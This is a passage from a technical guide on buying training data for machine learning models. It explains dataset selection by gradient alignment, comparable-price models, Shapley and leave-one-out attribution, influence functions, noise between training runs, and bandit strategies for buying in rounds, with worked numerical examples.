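Zeng and colleagues tested the method mainly on languages. The first experiment aimed to improve Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, at exam questions in Danish or Marathi. The datasets on offer were the 25 other languages in a public collection. In the second experiment, a smaller Qwen2.5 model was trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The target language was Thai, and the datasets on offer were the same problems in five other languages. The amount of training was the same however many datasets a method chose. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

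| How the datasets were chosen | Danish | Marathi | Thai mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.11 | 34.46 | 37.59 |
| One-step alignment | 46.10 | 34.48 | 37.80 |
| One-step alignment with overlap correction | 46.18 | 34.60 | 42.06 |
| Task vectors | 46.26 | 34.37 | 38.62 |
| Task vectors with overlap correction | 46.38 | 34.76 | 40.27 |

Alignment alone did no better than chance for Danish and Marathi. Correcting for overlap helped in every case, but in these two languages the best method beat a random choice by only about 0.3 points, worth $15,000 at $50,000 a point. The gain in Thai was about 4.5 points, but the test had only 250 problems, so that is about 11 more correct answers. The figures also overstate how well every method would do for a buyer, because each is the best result over several numbers of datasets, and a buyer has to decide how many to buy before seeing the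 results.

In the most direct test, Zeng and colleagues trained a Danish model on each of the 56 possible groups of three languages from a set of eight, and checked whether groups with higher scores gave larger improvements. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. One-step alignment had a correlation of −0.17, or −0.13 after the overlap correction. Task vectors had a correlation of 0.18, or 0.40 with the correction, and only the 0.40 was unlikely to be due to chance. The best method's top ten groups included four of the actual ten best, compared with about two for a random pick.

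The main attraction of the corrected gradient methods is that they need little computing time. DataModel, an alternative, trains on many random combinations of datasets and fits a regression to the results, which took 250 training runs for 25 languages. The corrected gradient methods matched or beat it in less than a hundredth of the computing time. In a test with 1,000 candidate groups of data, computing the gradients took 89 minutes, and solving the quadratic program took about two and a half minutes more.

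A buyer can also compute the scores on a small model and use them to choose data for a large one. Zeng and colleagues scored seven instruction-following datasets with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on the datasets they chose. The overlap correction raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2 points, and by 1.1 points for the largest model.

These scores aren't prices. The gradient is an average over examples, so a dataset of 1,000 records and one of a million records of the same kind get the same score, although the larger one is usually worth more. The limit k caps the number of datasets, not the amount spent. A dataset that scores 0.6 isn't worth twice as much as one that scores 0.3, because the scores approximate the fall in loss after a small step, and accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to that fall. Zeng and colleagues treat the scores as a ranking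 for one task and one model, and warn against pricing from them without human oversight. It makes sense to use the scores to cut a long list to two or three datasets, and then pay for a pilot on each.

### What a preview can hide

Pilots and gradient scores both assume that the preview is a random sample of the dataset, but the seller usually chooses it. Suppose 40% of the 30,000 records on offer are useful, the rest add nothing, and the seller shows only useful ones. The buyer in the pilot example would forecast a gain of a full point, worth $50,000. The real gain would come from only 12,000 records and be about 0.65 points, worth $33,000.

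A buyer can reduce this risk by asking the seller to fix the dataset first, and then naming at random the records it wants to see. But a fair sample can still miss a lot. If 6% of the records are faulty, a random preview of 50 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. Repetition inside the dataset is harder to spot. If 10,000 records are really 1,000 distinct records copied ten times each, a random preview of 20 will contain a repeated record only about one time in six. The other five times, the buyer will believe it is getting ten times as much data as it is. A count of distinct records from the seller would help, if the buyer can check it after delivery. (A later section covers tests of sellers' claims about quality.)

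If the seller won't give a free preview, the buyer can pay for a small random sample. *Data Acquisition for Improving Machine Learning Models* (Li, Yu and Koudas, 2021) studies a buyer that can request records by type, such as ten images of dogs, and receives a random selection of that type. The total number of records is fixed. In the paper's estimation-and-allocation method, the buyer first requests some records of each type to estimate how useful that type is, then requests the rest from the types that seem most useful. With a limit of 1,000 images and five types, for example, it might request 40 of each type and then allocate the remaining 800.

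Li and colleagues estimate value without retraining by measuring novelty, meaning how much the new records differ from the buyer's existing records of the same type. Novelty suits their setting because all the seller's data comes from the population that the buyer wants to model. In an open market, mislabelled or irrelevant records would also look novel, so a buyer would have to combine novelty with a check on relevance, such as gradient alignment.

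### Dividing a budget among sellers

A buyer with a fixed budget also has to decide how much to buy from each seller. If 20 sellers each offer 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their data, there are about 95 trillion possible purchases. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) suggests that marketplaces or sellers could test each dataset on common kinds of model and publish the accuracy with the listing. Buyers could use these results to discard weak datasets, but they still wouldn't know which of the good ones overlap.

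Chen and colleagues built a public benchmark called DAM (data acquisition for machine learning), part of the *DataPerf* (2022) collection. It simulates a market with several sellers and one buyer. Each seller publishes summary statistics, a few samples and a price for every quantity of its data. The buyer supplies its budget, the type of model it wants to train and its own test data. Entrants act as the broker, choosing how many records to buy from each seller within the budget and without seeing the sellers' full data. The benchmark then trains a classifier on the purchased data and scores it on the buyer's test data.

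The entrants' strategies did well in some of the simulated markets, but none was best in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is still hard to identify high-quality data reliably from what sellers reveal. Zeng and colleagues, reviewing the same results, note that strategies that used gradients to set the budget could do well across different markets. A buyer therefore has reason to test several strategies on its own past purchases before using one to spend a large budget. The benchmark cannot show how well the strategies would work if sellers chose flattering samples or changed their prices in response.

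### Predicting a price from comparable products

When a buyer sees only a description, it can look at what similar products cost, as estate agents do with houses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DaDaDa* that this method suits data better than the two other standard ones, which value an asset by its cost or by the income it will bring. They collected descriptions of 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces, including AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake and five Chinese exchanges. Only 4,929 had an explicit price. The rest were free or had negotiable prices.

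Sun and colleagues trained models to predict a product's listed price from its title, description, category, size, geographical coverage and terms of sale, leaving out the names of the seller and marketplace. The best model had an R² of 0.83, meaning it accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of price. Prices range so widely, from a cent per use to over $100,000 a year, that a model with this R² can still be far off on individual products. The average error was a factor of about 2.2, so a typical prediction for a product listed at $2,000 would be about $900 or $4,500. When they trained on eight marketplaces and predicted prices on the ninth, Snowflake, the R² was still about 0.74, but the average error grew to a factor of at least 4.5.

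Earlier, smaller studies reached similar accuracy. *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces* (Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2023) found 4,162 products with clear prices among more than 215,000 listings. The median price was $1,417 a month for subscriptions and $2,176 for one-off purchases, and the maximum was $500,000. The paper's best model had an R² of 0.84 on the logarithm of price. The data's subject and volume accounted for about two-thirds of the model's predictive power. Other features mattered in particular fields, such as how often the seller updated financial data, or whether marketing data could link records to the same person.

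Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Textual semantics and machine learning methods for data product pricing*, compared ways of turning product descriptions into numbers to predict prices, using 2,073 paid subscriptions on AWS Data Exchange. Their best model used a simple count of common words and had an R² of 0.72, although methods that capture meaning did better on average across six kinds of model. Words about health and demographics went with higher prices, and words about weather with lower ones. They also sorted the products into five price bands of similar size, and their best model picked the right band 77% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The middle band ran from about $420 to $1,250, so even a correct prediction left a wide range of possible prices.

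| Study | Products with a listed price | Best R² on log price |
|---|---|---|
| Azcoitia and colleagues | 4,162 | 0.84 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2,073 | 0.72 |
| Sun and colleagues | 4,929 | 0.83 in cross-validation; 0.74 on an unseen marketplace |

These models predict asking prices, which may be quite different from what buyers pay. A listing can stay up for years without a sale, and it doesn't show private discounts, bundles or special licence terms. The models' training data also leaves out products with negotiable prices, which made up 28% of those that Sun and colleagues collected and may well include the largest deals. The products collected are also a poor match for most training data. Many are marketing contact lists, financial feeds and location records, which companies buy to use directly.

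Sellers could also raise a dataset's predicted price by rewriting its description without changing the data, since the description mattered more than any other feature in Sun and colleagues' models. If many sellers set their prices from such a model, later versions would be trained on prices that earlier versions had suggested.

A model that predicts listed prices uses no information about the buyer, so its prediction doesn't measure the data's value to that buyer either. In the previous section, one buyer could pay up to $35,000 for 30,000 records that the other should have refused even as a gift. Suppose a model predicts a listed price of $8,000 for both buyers, and a typical error puts the real listed price between about $3,600 and $18,000. The first buyer can use the prediction to choose an opening offer well below its $35,000 limit. The second should not buy at any price in that range,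 even if the data looks cheap compared with similar products.

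## Measuring what each source contributed after training

After training a model on data from several sources, a buyer can measure what each source contributed instead of forecasting it. The buyer needs these measurements to decide which suppliers to keep and to split a payment among sellers who agreed to share in the gain. The model's test score shows only the combined effect of all the data, so the buyer has to work out each source's contribution separately.

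### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The most direct method is leave-one-out. The buyer retrains the model without one source and records how far the score falls. If U is utility and N is the full set of sources, the value of source i is

U(N) − U(N without i).

Suppose three sources together raise a model's score by 16 points. A and B hold the same records, which add 10 points whether the buyer uses one copy or both. C holds different records and adds 6 points whatever else the buyer has. Removing A or B alone leaves the score unchanged because the other still supplies the same records, while removing C lowers it by 6 points. The leave-one-out values of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 6.

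A buyer that paid these values at $10,000 a point would give C $60,000 and A and B nothing, although losing both A and B would cost it $100,000. The zeros are correct for a decision about one renewal, since the buyer can drop either A or B without loss. But once it drops B, A's value rises to 10 points, so the buyer has to measure again after every cut.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a jointly earned profit, splits the credit between duplicates. Jia (2020), in *What is my data worth?*, applies it to training data, a method known as Data Shapley. The sources join one at a time, and each gets credit for the gain at the moment it joins. Its value is its average credit over every possible order. For n sources, the formula is

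φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S with i) − U(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out source i, and |S| is the number of sources in that group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the sources in S come before i. With three sources there are six orderings.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
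| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the buyer paid these values in full, A and B would get $50,000 each and C would get $60,000. The total of $160,000 is the entire gain, so the buyer would make no profit. A buyer would more likely promise a share of the gain. At 40%, it would pay A and B $20,000 each and C $24,000, so it would still spend $20,000 on a copy it doesn't need.

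Jia argues for using this rule despite that drawback because it is the only one that distributes the whole gain, gives equal value to sources with identical contributions, gives nothing to a source that never contributes, and produces values that add up across tasks. The last property lets a buyer compute values separately for its French test and its German test and then add them.

So leave-one-out suits a decision about a single renewal, and Shapley suits dividing a fixed sum among sellers the buyer has already chosen. Neither is safe as a payment rule without further protections, because sellers can misreport their costs, as *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) argues, and can split or copy their data under false names, the subject of *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026). (Later sections cover both problems.)

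### Counting the training runs

Leave-one-out needs one training run with all the data, plus one run for each source with that source removed. An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every possible group of sources, including the empty group.

| Method | Training runs for n sources | Runs for 20 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| Shapley from 64 random orders | At most 64(n − 1) + 2 | At most 1,218 |
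| Influence functions | 1, plus calculations on the finished model | 1 |
| Single-run Shapley | 1, with extra calculations during training | 1 |

The usual way to approximate Shapley values is to sample orders at random. For each order, the buyer adds the sources one by one, retrains after each addition, and records the gain, then averages each source's gains over all the sampled orders. In the example, if A comes before B in three of four sampled orders, A's estimate is 7.5 points and B's is 2.5. A's gain in each order is either 10 points or zero, so after 64 orders the standard error is about 0.6 points, or $6,250. Reducing it to a tenth of that would take 6,400 orders.

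The computation grows quickly if the buyer wants a value for every record instead of every source. Jia's figure for random orders is roughly proportional to N² log N model scores for N records, or about 7 million for 1,000 records, ignoring constant factors. Jia and several co-authors developed another method that scores random groups of records and compares groups that contain one record but not another. The number of scores it needs is roughly proportional to N(log N)², or about 48,000 for 1,000 records.

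A nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple model whose training records can be valued without retraining. It labels a new example by copying the label of the most similar training record. Suppose there are three training records, and the nearest has the right label for a test example, the second-nearest has the wrong one and the furthest has the right one. Jia's method starts from the furthest record, which gets 1/3. The second gets 1/3 − 1/2, or −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1, or 5/6. The three values add up to 1, the score for a correct answer. With ten neighbours instead of one, the method valued 1.5 million images in a few seconds per test image on one processor. The values are exact for this classifier, but would be a proxy for a buyer training a neural network.

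*TRAK* (2023) starts from a different use of random groups, the DataModel regression described in the previous section. It calls that method an "oracle" because it accurately predicts what a model would do if trained on a different selection of data, but often with a prohibitive amount of computation. TRAK approximates the same scores from gradients. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also distinguishes methods that retrain on many subsets from gradient-based methods, which need much less computation.

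### Influence functions

Influence functions, a classical tool from robust statistics, estimate how the test loss would change if the buyer removed a training record, without retraining the model. At the end of training, the average loss is at a minimum, so the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. If one record is removed, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, and the parameters would shift until they did. The estimated shift is H⁻¹g/n, where g is the removed record's gradient, n is the number of records, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The dot product of this shift and the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated change in test loss.

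Suppose a model predicts every delivery time as the average of 100 past deliveries. The average is 7 days, but one record was mistyped as 27. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1 and the bad record's gradient is 7 − 27 = −20. The estimated shift from removing the record is −20/100, which would lower the prediction to 6.80 days. Retraining without it gives 6.798. If the test deliveries take 6 days, the slope of the test loss is 1, so the estimated fall in test loss is 0.20. The actual fall is 0.18 because the slope flattens as the prediction improves.

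For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) sorts the practical methods into three groups: solving for the shift step by step, replacing H with a smoother substitute, and restricting the calculation to a few directions.

The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which rarely happens with large neural networks. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises work by Bae and others, which found that influence calculations on neural networks can measure the model's response to a small change near where training ended, rather than the effect of retraining without the record. This can still help a buyer find bad records, but it doesn't measure what the buyer would lose by dropping a supplier.

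The same paper describes a gap that also affects retraining. In adaptive learning, a record can change which data the learner collects next, and a calculation that holds the rest of the dataset fixed leaves that effect out. For example, early labels from one supplier might lead a buyer to order more medical images and fewer street scenes.

### Shapley values from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by valuing data while the model trains. At each training step, each record in the small training batch gets the one-step alignment score from the previous section, multiplied by the learning rate. The fall in test loss during the step is approximately the sum of these terms, so each record's term is its Shapley value for the step. A record's total value is the sum of its terms over the whole run.

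Suppose a source's records have alignments of 1.1, 0.6 and −0.2 in three successive steps, and the learning rate is 0.01. The source's estimated contribution to the fall in test loss is 0.01 × (1.1 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.015. On GPT-2, an early language model, this approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at each step. A version that also accounts for curvature was within 4%.

Computing a separate gradient for every record would take too much memory, but in a neural network each layer's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and its error signals. The alignment between two records therefore equals the alignment of their inputs multiplied by the alignment of their error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. With enough memory, a training run that also values the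 records is as fast as an ordinary one.

Wang and colleagues used the method on the Pile, a large public text collection that others had already cleaned, and found that about 16% of it had negative value. Removing that text made the model learn faster and perform better. They also found that general text contributes most early in training, while text related to the test contributes most later. If sellers were paid by these scores, their income would depend partly on when the developer used their data. Training text also contributed substantially to the model's predictions on complete rewrites of that text, and Wang and colleagues argue that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work.

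Single-run scores divide credit for one finished model, while retraining measures a source's average contribution to all the models that the same procedure could produce. Single-run scores are arguably what the parties want when they split the revenue of a model already on sale, but the average is more useful for deciding whether to buy the data again.

The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the model directly along the gradients, but developers now train almost all large models with Adam or similar optimisers. Adam also uses past gradients, and takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been large. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, computed Shapley values by retraining under each optimiser and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the SGD and Adam values. Some of that disagreement may be noise,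 because Wang and colleagues describe values from retraining as highly unstable, but the result is still a strong reason not to use scores computed for one optimiser on a model trained with another.

Ding and colleagues then adapted the single-run method to Adam. They report that their scores have a correlation above 0.99 with true contributions under Adam, compared with about 0.11 and 0.74 for the older scores, and that training with their method runs at about 95% of normal speed. The new method holds Adam's history of past gradients fixed when it calculates each training record's contribution, so it may miss effects that carry over into later steps.

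They also tested whether the scores can trace text back to its source. They altered passages from the training data and measured how highly each method ranked the original, where 1 is best. For passages that copied part of the original exactly, simple word matching had an average rank of 1, the Adam version 3.4 and the older version 166. For new text that shared only the topic, the Adam version did best, at 69, while word matching fell to 328. Word matching takes little computation and can detect copying, but it is much less useful for tracing influence.

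### Small proxy models

Another way to save money is to run leave-one-out or Shapley on a much smaller model. A recent example is Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, who propose a pricing framework for language-model data. It combines four scores for each source, with default weights in brackets:

- text quality, measured before training from how unpredictable, well-formed and varied the words are (25%)
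- the leave-one-out gain on a small proxy model (35%)
- influence (20%)
- a Shapley value from 64 random orders (20%)

Each score runs from 0 for the lowest source to 1 for the highest. The price is a base rate per token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens and by (1 + β × the combined score), where β sets how much quality affects the price.

With β = 1, a source that came last on every measure would still earn the full base rate, even if it made the model worse. A source with the top score on every measure would earn twice as much per token. Because the formula multiplies by length, a seller might gain by padding a dataset even if the padding lowered the dataset's score.

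Xu and colleagues tested the scores on instructions, mathematics problems and descriptions of computer code. For each subject, they divided 12 training examples among four sources, three per source. The proxy was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, with 256 input features, rather than a language model. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the sources matched the reference ranking, averaged over the three subjects.

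| Score | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out gain on the proxy | 0.986 |
| Combined score, default weights | 0.483 |
| Number of rows | 0.203 |
| Text quality | 0.105 |
| Number of tokens | −0.007 |
| Shapley value | −0.042 |
| Influence | −0.932 |

The 0.986 figure is almost no evidence about larger models, because the reference is also a leave-one-out gain on the proxy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a check of internal consistency. The low Shapley figure isn't clearly a failure, since Shapley and leave-one-out values differ whenever sources overlap, as they did for A and B.

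The influence scores had a correlation close to −1 with the reference, which may be due to a sign error. Xu and colleagues' formula gives the change in test loss when a record is given more weight, so helpful records get negative scores. If they ranked the sources from highest to lowest without reversing the sign, influence agreed closely with the reference. They suggest that the scores did badly because the dataset was tiny and the curvature estimates were poor, but poor estimates would usually produce a correlation near zero.

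One way to estimate each source's gain on a larger model is to multiply its gain on the smaller proxy model by (proxy size ÷ target size) to the power 0.28. For a target 1,000 times as large, a gain of one point becomes about 0.14. Every source gets the same multiplier, so the ranking cannot change, and a dataset that helps only large models would still look worthless.

Other studies give better evidence that rankings from small models carry over to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences models consistently across sizes, and in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, scores from a 1-billion-parameter model helped choose data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues warn, though, that a proxy measures contributions to a different learning process. A proxy therefore seems reasonable for deciding which sources deserve a full test,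 but not for setting payment amounts.

### How many repeats a measurement needs

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the records are random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats each measured result as a true average plus noise from this randomness. The noise can easily exceed the contribution the buyer is trying to measure.

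Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the buyer trains once with a source and once without it, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. About one in four worthless sources would then appear to add at least half a point.

Repeating both runs r times and comparing the averages reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/r). To detect a true gain of δ points 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain, the buyer needs δ to be about 2.8 times that figure. This gives

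r ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

runs with the source and the same number without it. The table uses σ = 0.5, $50,000 a point and an assumed $1,000 per run.

| True gain | Value of the gain | Runs on each side | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $50,000 | 4 | $8,000 |
| 0.5 points | $25,000 | 16 | $32,000 |
| 0.25 points | $12,500 | 64 | $128,000 |
| 0.1 points | $5,000 | 400 | $800,000 |

Measuring a gain of less than about half a point costs more than the gain is worth. The buyer can estimate σ, the standard deviation between runs, typically to within about 25%, by training on the same data ten times before the comparison. If it has to estimate σ from the comparison itself, it needs one or two more runs on each side. Leave-one-out on 20 sources with 16 repeats takes 336 runs, even though every comparison uses the same runs with all the data.

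Adding test questions doesn't replace repeated training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that a single run supplies the answers to every test question, so the errors on different questions are related. An unlucky run can score badly on every question. Some attribution methods that need less computation also include random steps, so researchers commonly average several sets of scores.

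Data can also affect how much results vary between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines a record's influence as the change it causes in the distribution of possible models, which can be in the average or the spread. Suppose a model scores 88% on average, with a standard deviation of one point, and the buyer's customer requires at least 87%. A single training run would meet the requirement about 84% of the time. A source that halved the spread without changing the average would raise that to about 98%, but comparing average scores would give the source a value of zero.

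Another option is to change how Shapley values weight the groups of sources. Data Banzhaf, which *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* lists among the variants that are more stable under noise, gives every group equal weight. However, its values don't have to add up to the total gain. If three identical sources together add 10 points, Shapley gives each 3.33 points, but Banzhaf gives each 2.5 and leaves 2.5 unassigned.

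### Pricing when the buyer cannot afford to retrain

A buyer with 100 offers would need 1,616 runs for leave-one-out with 16 repeats, which would cost about $1.6 million at $1,000 each. *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* (ICML 2026) studies buyers with too little computing power to find the best purchases by retraining. In its model, "pricing with an attribution oracle", the buyer relies instead on an oracle, a procedure that supplies attribution estimates. The model follows existing practice in data selection, and the paper analyses it in theory and in experiments.

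Any of the methods in this section that need less compute could serve as the oracle. The buyer in the example could use one to pick the ten most promising datasets and retrain only for those, which takes 176 runs instead of 1,616. This is worthwhile only if the good datasets reach the top ten. In the Danish experiment by Zeng and colleagues, fewer than half of the best groups did.

Errors in the estimates also affect which sellers agree to a deal. Suppose every dataset is worth $10,000 to the buyer and costs its seller $9,000, and the oracle's estimate is equally likely to be $4,000 too high or too low. A buyer that offers the full estimate will pay $14,000 for each dataset it gets, because sellers offered $6,000 will refuse, so it loses $4,000 on every purchase. If the buyer offered $5,000 less than each estimate, the same sellers would accept $9,000 and the buyer would make $1,000 each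 time. The right reduction depends on the size of the oracle's errors, which the buyer can learn by retraining for a few datasets and comparing the results with the oracle's estimates.

### Overfitting to the validation set

All these methods score sources on a validation set, which is a set of test examples that the buyer keeps out of training. If the buyer uses the same set to compare many sources, some will do well on it by luck. Suppose the set has 1,000 questions, and adding a worthless source changes whether the model is right on 50 of them, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The score would typically move up or down by about 0.7 percentage points. Among 20 such sources, the best would appear to add about 1.3 points, so a buyer paying $50,000 a point would pay about $66,000 for a worthless source.

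More training runs would not remove this error, because the same test questions can favour the same source every time. The buyer can instead split its test questions into two halves, using one to choose among the sources and the other, only once, to measure the gain it will pay for. A source that looked useful only by luck has an expected gain of zero on the second half. Using four times as many questions would also halve the error.

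Single-run Shapley requires the buyer to have its validation data ready before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A buyer that later wants scores based on a different test has to train again. If the buyer removes every record with a negative score, it has in effect used the validation set to train the model, so it needs separate examples to check whether the model improved.

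The buyer also has to decide how much of this to tell the sellers. A seller that receives a score for every record and can submit new data repeatedly can gradually fit its data to the validation set. Fu and colleagues add that scores can expose other people's data, for instance by showing that a particular record was in the training set or was unusual. In the example with three sources, if A knows that its records add 10 points on their own and then receives a leave-one-out value of zero, it can infer that another seller supplied much the same data.

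## Buying in rounds while learning which sources help

A buyer that spends its budget in rounds can measure the gain from each batch before choosing the next, while one that spends it all at once learns which sources were good only after the money is gone. In each round, the buyer has to choose between testing a source it knows little about (exploring) and buying from the source with the best results so far (exploiting). If it explores too little, it may settle for a mediocre source, and if it explores too much, it wastes money on sources it already has good reason to avoid. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") by playing them.

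### A fixed pilot, then commitment

Suppose a buyer has $100,000 and three vendors each charge $2,000 a batch, so it can buy 50 batches. The buyer values each point of accuracy at $10,000. A batch from vendor A adds 0.5 points, one from B adds 0.4 and one from C adds 0.2, so they are worth $5,000, $4,000 and $2,000. The buyer doesn't know these values, but it can measure each batch's gain with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or $1,000. For now, assume that a vendor's batches keep the same value however many the buyer takes.

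The simplest plan is to test every vendor a fixed number of times and spend the rest of the budget on the one that performs best. A longer pilot costs more but leaves less error. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) analyzes repeated purchasing and shows that the error left after M pilot rounds is at most proportional to 1/√M, ignoring logarithms. Balancing the cost of the pilot against the loss from that error gives a pilot of roughly T^(2/3) rounds out of T. For 50 batches that is about 14, so buying five from each vendor is reasonable.

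The buyer then takes 15 batches in the pilot and 35 more from A, for gains worth $230,000. Buying all 50 from A would have brought $250,000, so the regret is $20,000. There is about a 6% chance that noise in the pilot makes B look better than A, which would add $35,000 to the regret. A pilot of two batches from each vendor would have a lower expected regret, about $15,000 instead of $22,000, although it would pick B about one time in six. But the buyer can't work out the best pilot length without knowing how much the vendors' batches differ in value, which is what the pilot is meant to find out.

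### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The upper-confidence-bound rule needs no fixed pilot. The buyer takes one batch from each vendor, then always buys from the vendor with the highest index:

indexᵢ = x̄ᵢ + σ√(2 ln t / nᵢ)

x̄ᵢ is the average measured gain from vendor i, nᵢ is the number of batches bought from it, t is the number bought from all vendors so far, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the buyer buys more from a vendor and grows slowly while the buyer buys only from others. If vendors charge different prices for a batch, the buyer can subtract each vendor's price from its average gain.

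Suppose the measured averages equal the true values. After one batch from each vendor, the bonus is $1,000 × √(2 ln 3), or about $1,480, so the indices for A, B and C are $6,480, $5,480 and $3,480, and the buyer returns to A. After five batches from A, its index has fallen to $5,880 while B's has risen to $5,970, so the eighth batch comes from B. The buyer returns to B for the 17th and 32nd batches and never returns to C.

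| Plan | Batches from A, B, C | Value of gains | Regret | Batches tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of five each, then A | 40, 5, 5 | $230,000 | $20,000 | 15 |
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 45, 4, 1 | $243,000 | $7,000 | 50 |
| A only, with hindsight | 50, 0, 0 | $250,000 | $0 | 0 |

Unlucky measurements can mislead the adaptive rule too, so its average regret would be higher than $7,000. But unlike a buyer that commits after a pilot, it can recover, because a neglected vendor's bonus keeps growing until the rule tries that vendor again. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* bounds the number of wrong choices under an upper-confidence rule by a multiple of 1/ρ², again ignoring logarithms, where ρ is the margin between the options. A vendor almost as good as the best therefore takes longest to rule out, though buying from it by mistake also costs least.

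The exploration bonus matters most early on. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), a data collector uses the rule to choose individual records, and a privacy budget limits how much it can query each one. The collector rarely reached its target when the privacy budget was below 20 or the bonus was zero. Its few successes with a small privacy budget often came from lucky early picks.

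### The cost of each test

Before testing costs, the adaptive rule earns $13,000 more than the pilot in this example, but it has to test every batch. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the previous section, measuring a batch's effect with a standard error of 0.1 points takes 50 runs before the batch and 50 after. The runs after one batch can serve as the runs before the next, so each test needs 50 new runs, which cost $250 for a small classifier at $5 a run. Testing then costs $12,500 under the adaptive rule and $3,750 under the pilot, which reduces the adaptive rule's lead to $4,250. If a test costs more than about $370, the pilot is the better plan.

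At $1,000 a run, a single test would cost $50,000, and neither plan would make sense. A buyer with a large model can test on a small proxy model, buy larger batches whose gains stand out from the noise, or judge batches by a measure that needs no retraining.

### When each batch is worth less than the last

The example assumed that A's fiftieth batch is worth as much as its first, but learning curves usually flatten. Suppose instead that each batch bought from a vendor lowers the value of that vendor's next batch by $100. A's batches are then worth $5,000, $4,900, $4,800 and so on, and the eleventh is worth $4,000, the same as B's first. A buyer that knew these values would buy 30 batches from A and 20 from B, gaining $167,500, compared with $127,500 from buying all 50 from A.

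In a rotting bandit problem, the reward from each source falls as it is used. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) explains that a buyer who knows how each vendor's value declines gets the highest total by always buying the batch that is worth most now. The paper measures regret against the best division of purchases among sources, because the best single source is no longer the right comparison.

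A buyer that doesn't know how fast a vendor's gains decline can overvalue the vendor by using the ordinary index, because old results inflate the average. After 20 batches from A, the average gain is $4,050, but the next batch is worth $3,000. The average of the last five batches is $3,300, which is closer but noisier, with a standard error of about $450 instead of $220.

Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2024), in *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints*, adjust the length of this window as results come in. They prove tight bounds on regret in two cases: when the total fall in value is limited, and when the number of falls is limited but each can be large. A vendor whose data gradually becomes repetitive would fit the first case, and one that runs out of good material and starts sending filler would fit the second.

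Data can also lose value while the buyer isn't buying it. News goes stale, and a batch from A can make B's data redundant. Always taking the batch that is worth most now can fail badly in these cases, even for a buyer that knows every current value. Suppose a buyer takes one batch per round. An archive offers 25 batches worth $5,000 each, and a news feed offers batches worth $4,000 each, but only for the next 25 rounds. A buyer that always takes the more valuable batch buys the whole archive first, by which time the feed is worthless, and ends with data worth $125,000. Buying from the feed first and the archive later would have yielded $225,000. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that in the worst case this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that no learning strategy can avoid it in every case. A buyer should therefore ask vendors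 what will still be on offer later, because it can't learn this from past gains.

### Estimating first or learning throughout

The estimation-and-allocation method of Li and colleagues, described earlier, is a pilot followed by commitment. To score the novelty of each type of record, it has a simple classifier try to tell new records from those the buyer already has. The score is the share of new records that the classifier recognises as new.

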